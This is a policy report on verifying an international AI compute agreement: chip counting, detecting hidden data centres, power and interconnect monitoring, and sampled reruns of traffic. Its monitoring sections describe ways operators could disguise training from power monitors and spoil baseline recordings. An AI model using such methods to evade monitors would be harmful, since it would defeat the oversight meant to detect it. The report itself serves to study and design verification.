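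This gives owners a reason to destroy dead chips promptly, since each one counts towards the ceiling. It would also be a nuisance, because a data centre with 100,000 chips, of which 3 per cent failed each year, would have about eight dead chips a day. It would make sense to lock them in a sealed container and have inspectors destroy them in batches, though the ceiling would then need a small allowance for chips awaiting destruction.

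With all these records, the parties can keep a running balance:

chips now = chips at the last count + deliveries + transfers in − transfers out − certified destruction.

Suppose a party starts the year with 3 million chips, receives 400,000 new ones, sends 50,000 abroad and destroys 100,000. It should end with 3.25 million. If inspectors then pick 300 serial numbers at random from its registers and cannot find six of those chips, their best estimate is that 2 per cent, or 65,000, are missing.

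With a sample that small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24,000 to 140,000 missing chips. Careless paperwork might explain the lower figure, but the higher one could fill a large secret data centre. If the inspectors checked 3,000 serial numbers and could not find 60 of the chips, the range would narrow to roughly 50,000 to 83,000, and the party would have to explain the shortfall.

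## Looking for undeclared capacity

If 65,000 chips are missing from a party's registers, the other party still has to find out where they are. It also has to worry about chips that never appeared in a register, such as those smuggled in before the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that a party has hidden. They think chip tracking can cover new chips and that governments could, in the worst case, switch off monitored data centres. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible before the other two do, and an agreement that can't find them covers only the chips a party chooses to show. The eight published proposals they compared focus more on monitored chips than on the other two problems.

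In principle, the search has to succeed only once, because a party can't add to its hidden stock later if monitors follow every new chip from the factory. It would have to set aside any hidden chips before the agreement began, and a long negotiation would give it time to do that.

### Satellite images, heat and exhaust

The obvious way to start is with satellite images, which a state can take of a rival's territory without permission. Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the massive chillers are hard to hide and are a key reason large sites can be found.

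Analysts can often estimate a site's size too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates a Google data centre in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, using satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about Google's chips. A secret site would have no public filings, so any estimate of its size would be much rougher.

Infrared images can reveal whether a data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart note that the temperature of a working data centre may barely change over the day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think states could use both kinds of image for verification within a year. But they warn that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. A 50-megawatt building could hold tens of thousands of AI chips or none,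 and the difference would greatly affect a country's share of computing capacity.

Exhaust can be another sign of very large sites that have their own power plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide emissions from space* describes a 2026 study that used a NASA satellite instrument to measure exhaust from the gas plant powering Colossus 2, whose chips needed nearly a gigawatt in July. The instrument covers the contiguous United States, so it couldn't be used to look for sites in China. Colossus 2 is also about a hundred times larger than the sites that are hardest to find.

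Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that images are most useful while a site on the seabed is under construction or repair. The same is probably true on land, where trenches, cranes and new power lines are easier to notice than a finished building. A party that archives images can check what happened at a suspicious site years earlier.

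### Electricity, purchases and permits

A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, which stands out in a utility's records, but some other sites have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government with something to hide could block. If a site generates its own power, the utility may have no record of it.

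Purchasing records can reveal quantities of chips too small for satellites to find. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* likewise studied thousands of procurement documents from China's military and found that it was acquiring advanced American chips.

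These searches worked because Chinese institutions published their purchases, and a government planning a secret data centre would presumably stop them from doing so. It would have less control over foreign suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to look for hidden sites, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. If a manufacturer had delivered cooling equipment for 40 megawatts to an address with no declared data centre, inspectors would have good reason to ask about it.

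Permits and news reports help most with large commercial projects. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. The warning is about the United States, where anyone can read local newspapers and planning records.

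### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intercepted communications are of limited use. Training a model requires heavy traffic between chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. They could help most with underground sites, which cameras can't see.

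People may be the best source of information about undeclared capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people know about a secret data centre and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 63 per cent. With 20 people it is under 10 per cent, which is one reason small projects are safer for a cheating state. People on a secret project may influence one another, but the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number who know.

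Several proposals include legal protection for whistleblowers. This should work reasonably well against a company that is hiding chips from its own government. If the government itself is cheating, an engineer would have little reason to rely on its protection, so protection would have to come from the other party or an international body.

### Inspections on demand

Inspectors eventually have to go inside a suspect building. Baker and colleagues include inspections for undeclared clusters among their verification methods. They also suggest checking a declared data centre against its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips.

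An inspection on demand can settle questions that satellites cannot, but only if the host lets the inspectors in. The CFE Treaty did not require hosts to do so at unlisted places. An AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation, but governments would then worry about inspectors visiting military bases that have nothing to do with AI.

| Method | Does the state under suspicion have to agree? |
| --- | --- |
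| Satellite images, visible or infrared | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, because they enter its airspace |
| Electricity records | Usually, because utilities have to cooperate |
| Published purchases, permits and trade data | No, but it can stop publishing its own |
| Foreign suppliers' records | No, but the suppliers or their governments do |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | No |
| Sensors on the ground | Yes, unless a rival places them secretly |
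| Inspections on demand | Yes, in advance by treaty and again at the door |

The methods work much better together. Suppose images leave 2,000 buildings that could be hidden data centres, and the treaty allows 20 inspections a year. If one of the buildings is a hidden data centre and inspectors choose at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of visiting it that year. If electricity records rule out 95 per cent of the buildings and purchasing records rule out 90 per cent of the rest, only ten remain and inspectors can visit them all. But either set of records could wrongly rule out the hidden data centre. If each has a one-in-five chance of doing so, inspectors will find it only 64 per cent of the time.

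### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can usually detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. The chance of detection drops steeply below that size because the cooling equipment looks more like that of other facilities.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
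| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind |

The number of places to search also grows as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, and one of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Neither estimate includes buildings that merely resemble data centres.

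The 10-megawatt limit is based partly on a small test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the test included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, since a program that could recognise half of them would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

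False alarms matter too. If a country has a million large buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts have to investigate a thousand buildings. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts than Clymer did, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that these agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The estimate is much less reassuring if sites are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They use chip ownership records to put a rough upper bound of a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. They say the uncertainty is large and researchers have not studied concealment enough.

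Whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 H100s do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year. In three days they would reach 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27, which would take the same site about eight years. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need ten months.

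MIRI's limit for undeclared clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably find only clusters roughly 600 times that size or larger. For clusters between those sizes, the parties would depend on sales records, informants and each other's honesty.

### Plan A's estimate of 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and the parties could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that the parties could declare.

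According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located sites that house 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so two governments could probably find more. To reach 98.5 per cent, they would still need declarations, company records and intelligence to account for most of the remaining chips.

Company records are weakest for smuggled chips, which are the ones a rival would worry about most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China, less than half the median estimate of 660,000. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 660,000 is 3.3 per cent, more than twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. Many of the smuggled chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, but they wouldn't find them through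 Nvidia's customer list.

The published percentages also refer to different totals. *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5 per cent to each country's own chips, so if China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it could hide 42,000. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. That is a larger amount, 100,000 H100-equivalents out of 20 million, or 3.6 per cent of China's stock.

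Scott Alexander reports the team's calculation that a hidden project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A commenter defending the modelling under Mowshowitz's post estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a secret project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a risk of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal, or gets close enough to force the other parties to respond. These two probabilities are for different events, so they don't contradict each other, but both depend heavily on guesses about future algorithms.

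Friedman objects that such a system would require more trust than its designers suggest, because the parties would still have to trust baseline declarations, inspectors, monitoring equipment and the rules for judging evidence. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, although in the scenario nearly all the world's compute is under verification within about three years. The missing technology is a bigger problem for checking what chips do than for finding them, since satellites and sales records already exist. His point about declarations is harder to answer, because inspectors can't know they have found 98.5 per cent of a country's chips without knowing how many it has.

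### What a hidden remainder does to the shares

If the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents, the follower has 1 million, and each hides 1.5 per cent, the leader conceals 150,000 and the follower 15,000. Their ratio is still 10:1, and neither gains much if the agreement limits only the total.

The effect is larger if the agreement also restricts use. Suppose each state may use 20 per cent of its capacity for development and must keep the rest for deployment. The leader then has 2 million H100-equivalents for permitted development. If it uses all of its hidden 150,000 for development, it adds 7.5 per cent to that capacity. The follower's hidden 15,000 add the same percentage to its permitted 200,000. In general, the increase is the hidden fraction of the stock divided by the fraction permitted for development.

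| Hidden share of the stock | If 100% may be used for development | If 20% may | If 5% may |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 1.5% more | 7.5% more | 30% more |
| 5% | 5% more | 25% more | 100% more |

If the agreement bans AI development completely, hidden chips are the only ones used for it. A stricter agreement therefore needs better detection, even though the number of hidden chips is the same.

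These averages understate what one secret project could do. If five companies share the leader's permitted 2 million equally, each has 400,000. A hidden project with 150,000 would have more than a third as much capacity as each company, and it would not have to follow their safety rules.

Cheating by one side changes the balance more. If the follower has 150,000 hidden chips on top of its declared million, the ratio of total stocks falls from 10:1 to 8.7:1, which the leader might tolerate. But the follower now has 350,000 H100-equivalents for development against the leader's 2 million, so the development ratio falls to 5.7:1.

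The follower would find it harder to hide that many, because they are 13 per cent of its chips. The leader could hide the same number among the errors in its records. On the other hand, 15,000 chips would fit in two sites too small for satellites to find reliably, while 150,000 would need about 17. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the other side has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of two sites and an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one of 17. The same percentage of hidden chips is therefore not equally easy to detect in both countries.

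### How much error a deal can tolerate

Hidden capacity of a few per cent matters little to the balance between two rivals. But a ban on a particular dangerous model requires a limit on the absolute number of hidden chips, because the model needs the same amount of computing in a large country as in a small one.

One way to set that number is to calculate how long hidden chips would take to train a forbidden model. Suppose training takes 10^27 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 150,000 hidden H100s would finish in under seven months, and 15,000 would take about five and a half years. If the parties think they need two years to find a secret project and respond, they could tolerate at most about 42,000 hidden H100s.

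Better algorithms shrink this margin. If the computing needed to train the model halves every year, after three years training will take 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which the 15,000 chips can do in about eight months. The tolerable number of chips falls from 42,000 to around 5,000, which would fit in a site half the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Newer chips make the problem worse because they provide more computing for the same power. Epoch AI's figures for Google Omaha imply about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt now and 2,290 in late 2028. At those densities, a 10-megawatt site would hold 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 in late 2028. Strict tracking of new chips would keep most of that improvement out of hidden sites, but a state that joins in 2028 could have hidden newer chips before it signed.

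*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that inspectors also have to account for a larger share of the permitted stock as it grows. To rule out 150,000 hidden H100-equivalents in a stock of 10 million, they have to account for 98.5 per cent. Under Plan A's American ceiling of 5 billion for 2032, they would have to account for 99.997 per cent. Plan A allows this growth so that permitted projects stay well ahead of any secret one. A freeze would make the counting easier, but it would also make it easier for a hidden project to catch up.

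Neither approach works indefinitely. Alexander expects a deal between states that don't trust each other to become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new training methods can spread the work over distant machines with slow connections, and perhaps over consumer chips, which their analysis leaves out. If training spreads this way, inspectors will have to look for computers in many ordinary rooms instead of a few large buildings.

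## Checking what the capacity is used for

If an agreement divides only hardware, inspectors can verify it by counting the declared chips and searching for hidden ones. If the agreement also limits how much of its capacity each state may use for development, inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips are used for.

In the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. An apportionment agreement could apply the same split to each state's total. In the earlier example, the leader could then use 2 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents for research and development, and the follower could use 200,000 of its 1 million.

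A state could gain far more by misusing declared chips than by hiding a few. Hiding 1.5 per cent of its stock would gain the follower only 15,000 chips. If it instead secretly moved half of its 800,000 deployment chips to development, it would triple its development capacity to 600,000 chips and shrink the leader's advantage in development from 10:1 to 3.3:1, while every chip remained in the register.

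### Where deployment ends and development begins

The line is hard to draw because developers run finished models in order to build new ones:

- A company can have a model write millions of worked maths problems and then train the next model on them. Until that training starts, the chips do the same work as when they answer customers.
- In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts can take much of the computing, and each is an ordinary run of the model.
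- AI agents that write code or plan experiments for the next model are finished models in use.
- A customer may pay to have a model adjusted to its own data, which is training but also serves a customer.

It would be better to define development by purpose, so that it includes whatever a developer runs for itself. If deployment meant any running of a finished model, the leader could use all 8 million of its deployment chips to generate training data and keep its 2 million development chips for training. Even with a definition based on purpose, a company could set up a subsidiary to pose as a customer, so inspectors would need to know who sent each request and why.

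The requests sent to AI models could reveal some of what the capacity is used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers over all prompts, outputs and tool use to spot restricted research, and reviewing training data for prohibited material. It warns that running models takes relatively few chips, so these checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

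The parties also have to decide whether the 80 per cent refers to chips or to calculations. Suppose the leader's deployment chips stand idle 30 per cent of the time because customers send fewer requests at night. The unused capacity equals 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the development budget. A budget in chips would forbid research on these chips during idle hours, which companies would call a waste. A budget in calculations would allow some research, but inspectors would have to follow each chip's work hour by hour.

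The easiest arrangement to check would put development and deployment in separate buildings. Any large training run in a deployment building would be a violation, so inspectors there would need to determine only whether one had occurred, rather than what percentage of the computing was used for development. Most of the tests that researchers published in 2026 address that question.

### What states could verify today

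*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families and assesses how well states could verify each.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
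| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting a computing emergency and responding to it | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

National shares in a common machine, like those in LUMI, belong to the third family, so states could verify them now. They can't yet verify the 80–20 budget, because it is a rule on computing in data centres.

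The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more positive assessment. It lists the division of compute between training and running models among the things that states could verify now or in the near future. The difference may be partly because Harack and colleagues set a demanding standard for verification. They assumed that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties might have to cover even military and intelligence uses.

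Baker and colleagues, also in July 2025, described six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

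How much the six layers together improve detection depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each has an even chance of missing a violation, all six will miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time. But a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also guard against spies and coach the people inspectors interview. If those three layers always fail together, the chance that all six miss the violation rises to about 6 per cent.

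States could start with the layers that rely on people, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. That may be why seven of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten rely on inspectors at the sites, while only three include rerunning declared work. Scher and Thiergart found most technical methods years from ready, but thought closer physical access could often substitute for them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

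### Features built into chips

The best place to record a chip's work is on the chip itself. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some also have confidential computing, which seals off a running program so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. With both, a chip could keep a signed log of the programs it ran, and inspectors could compare the log with the operator's declaration.

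Neither side would have much reason to trust a log from a chip that the other side designed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes sabotage that researchers hid in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The sabotage added no circuits and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Some existing chips are too insecure for this method, and owners might have to replace them.

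Engineers could instead attach a separate security processor to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think one version would take less than two years to design and test. The two governments would still have to agree on who makes the processor.

### Measuring power

Chips measure their own power use and temperature, but the operator's software reads those figures and could replay old ones. Inspectors can avoid this problem by putting their own sensor on the power cable.

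For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks, including idling. A program that learned from these recordings distinguished between training, running models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly when the chip updated the model's weights, because this step is limited by memory and draws power in a distinctive pattern.

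They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which scattered small weight updates among ordinary requests, in 48 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that flags the short dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. However, they wrote the rule for this disguise, so a state with more time and money might find another disguise that defeats it.

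Inspectors could record permitted work and treat anything else as suspicious, so they would not have to guess how forbidden work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of such a monitor on one H200 GPU. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training inserted among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

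One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip. With a million monitored chips, it would mean about 114,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to respond only when thousands of chips raise an alarm together, as would happen during a large training run.

The operator could also spoil the recording of permitted work. In Kimpson's test, mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of permitted work completely hid one kind of disguised training from the monitor. The monitor still detected undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control the chips closely while making these recordings.

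A meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then slow down while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a site in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a run. That would be about three false alarms per site each day.

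Watching for a whole day works better. Even against the most effective disguise found, which varies the amount of work in each cycle, the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs, with a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. For 200 sites, that is about 73 false alarms a year, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the follower's 400,000 diverted chips would do the work of only 110,000 to 210,000.

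These results are promising but come from a simulated data centre. The main simulation assumes that the rhythm reaches the meter unchanged, but an operator could install batteries to smooth it and say, perhaps truthfully, that the power grid needs them. Any other machine with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

### Limits on links between servers

Instead of trying to recognise large training runs in deployment buildings, inspectors could make them impractical by strictly limiting traffic between groups of servers. Training one large model on many servers requires them to exchange updates to the model constantly. When the servers are serving customers, each group can answer its own requests without the others, so the limit would hardly affect that work.

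Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small version with two servers of two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, while serving requests sent about 10 kilobytes a second, a 100,000-fold difference. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Text, image and video generation all stayed below it, though image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so the parties would need an exception for that.

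For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange involves an estimated 1.34 terabytes of data. At 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take over 15 days, but ordinary training needs one every few seconds.

The main weakness of this method is that training can be done with less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such technique, in which each server trains alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. Traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the limit. With a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and ten-second steps, the servers would train for 83 minutes and then wait 15 days, making training about 270 times slower. But if the exchange could be compressed 100-fold without making the model worse, the wait would drop to under four hours and training would be less than four times slower.

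The size of each group also affects how much training it could do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, bans training. As chips get faster, the groups would have to be smaller. The draft would also allow limits on the chips' speed and numerical precision.

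In the prototype, monitoring software on the operator's own machines reports the traffic, and the simplest version relies on the operator's word that the reports are complete. A physical limit would be harder to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that the engineering firm Amodo Design built one in 2026 that works on individual server trays.

Link limits would work well for enforcing a ban on large training runs in deployment buildings. They would not stop a company from using those buildings to generate training data, because the traffic would look much the same as customers' requests and the model's answers.

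### Recording the traffic and rerunning samples

To distinguish between uses of a finished model, inspectors need evidence of its inputs and outputs. They can get it without reading everything by using hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Anyone with a file can calculate its hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a different hash.

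Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that hashes all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It also removes places where an operator could hide messages, such as the exact timing of data packets. Cankaya's working paper describes how inspectors would use the hashes:

1. The device sends the hashes to both sides, while the operator keeps the original data and a list of the work it belongs to.
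2. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random.
3. The operator brings the matching data into an isolated room at the data centre. If it does not produce the same hashes, the operator has failed the check.
4. Computers in the room run the declared model again on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. The computers check whether the work was of a permitted kind, and only their verdict leaves the room.

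As with visits to sites, random checks catch widespread cheating much more easily than rare cheating. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Cankaya considers the hardest case to be a state secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose, which might take only a few requests.

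The reruns need little hardware. If inspectors reran one request in 10,000, checking the leader's 8 million deployment chips would take about 800 H100-equivalents, or a few times that if the reruns were less efficient.

Exact comparison is difficult because chips round numbers and can give slightly different results when they do the same sums in a different order. Engineers can fix the order, or record enough detail to reproduce it, but hardware faults will still cause some mismatches. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so a fault in one piece per million would produce a few unexplained mismatches daily. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing them all would let a cheating state pass off its violations as faults. The working paper proposes finding the usual causes in advance and agreeing on how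 much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation, but leaves the details open.

#### Accounting for the remaining time

A correct sample shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done something else as well. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator adds up its declared work and shows that too few hours remain for a violation.

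Suppose a deployment building with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared work accounts for 70 million of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the other 2 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, could perform about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. Three per cent of the leader's 8 million deployment chips would be 240,000 H100-equivalents, more than the follower's whole development budget.

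Accounting alone is therefore too imprecise to enforce the 80–20 budget between states of such different sizes. It becomes much more useful with link limits, because scattered hours on isolated groups of chips are hard to combine into one large training run.

#### What it would cost

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices to record traffic on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre. Recording traffic inside the building would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and is much harder, because there is so much more of it. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million for the external links and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Copper cables inside the racks would be a further problem, because a simple piece of glass can split the signal in optical fibre but not in copper.

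Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is similar, at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. The world spent almost $1 trillion on data centres this year, so that would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. None of these figures comes from a full-size installation, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would not be a serious obstacle.

### A data centre that both sides trust

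The reruns need computers that both sides can trust. The operator could rig its own computers to give false results, and the inspectors could use theirs to copy the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, from the building to the chips and the code, and that runs the comparisons without showing either side the other's data. They consider putting it in neutral territory. Baker and colleagues would use small clusters that both sides can physically guard.

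States could build such a site openly, with inspectors from both sides present from the start, which is easier than checking an existing one. They would still have to trust the chips. Scher and Thiergart say the idea would be hard to carry out. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on chips that two rivals can both trust, and notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

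Cankaya would have each side bring its own computer to the isolated room. Both computers receive the same data and rerun the work, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts match. Simple optical parts control where the data can go. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors' computer sends, and one-way links stop data from flowing back. These parts contain no chips, so both sides can examine them under a microscope.

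This seems more practical than a neutral site, since it doesn't require trusted chips and the operator's data stays in its own building. But every large data centre would need a room, and each side would have to let the other install a computer in some of its most valuable facilities.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. Such a proof lets an operator show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that this can work for the largest training runs, where limits on computing currently depend on companies' own reports. Cankaya keeps these proofs as a second option until they mature.

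*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, proposes a simpler check of whether all of an operator's work splits into small, separate pieces. A model's answer to a request depends on a fixed model and a small amount of input, while a step in a large training run also depends on everything the model has learned so far. If the operator can show that all its work splits this way, inspectors can rule out large training runs without learning what the pieces were.

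### Military and commercial secrets

Inspectors need to see enough to judge whether a state is complying, but states worry that revealing this information will make them less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some agreements.

Governments would probably ask to exempt military computing, which would have the same effect as hiding chips. If 5 per cent of each state's capacity is exempt, the leader gets 500,000 H100-equivalents that nobody checks, equal to a quarter of its development budget. The parties could instead use only power meters and link limits at military data centres, since these do not reveal the models' outputs. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors do not need to enter a base.

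Trade secrets are harder to protect than trained models because they are much smaller. If a hidden channel leaked 1,000 bits a second from the isolated room, a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak, while a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take four minutes. Cankaya's design is meant to close these channels, but a deliberate fault in the inspectors' computer can still reveal one bit, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

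Plan A's research transparency would avoid part of the problem, because companies would already have given up the secrets that inspectors might steal. Kokotajlo still wants customers' conversations to stay private. An agreement that lets companies keep their methods secret would need much better safeguards.

### Monitoring as surveillance

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let governments spy on almost everyone, because it would make nearly all use of AI physically accessible to them as readable text. If people come to rely on AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, a government that can read these exchanges can see most of what matters in a society. The paper compares this to giving the state access to every file on everyone's computer.

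Plan A includes only limited privacy protection. According to the critic, it reserves 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that guarantee not to keep customers' data, and allows up to 100 million with a weaker guarantee and 100 billion with none. The full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the capacity. The critic also points out that the plan has elaborate ways to stop states from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

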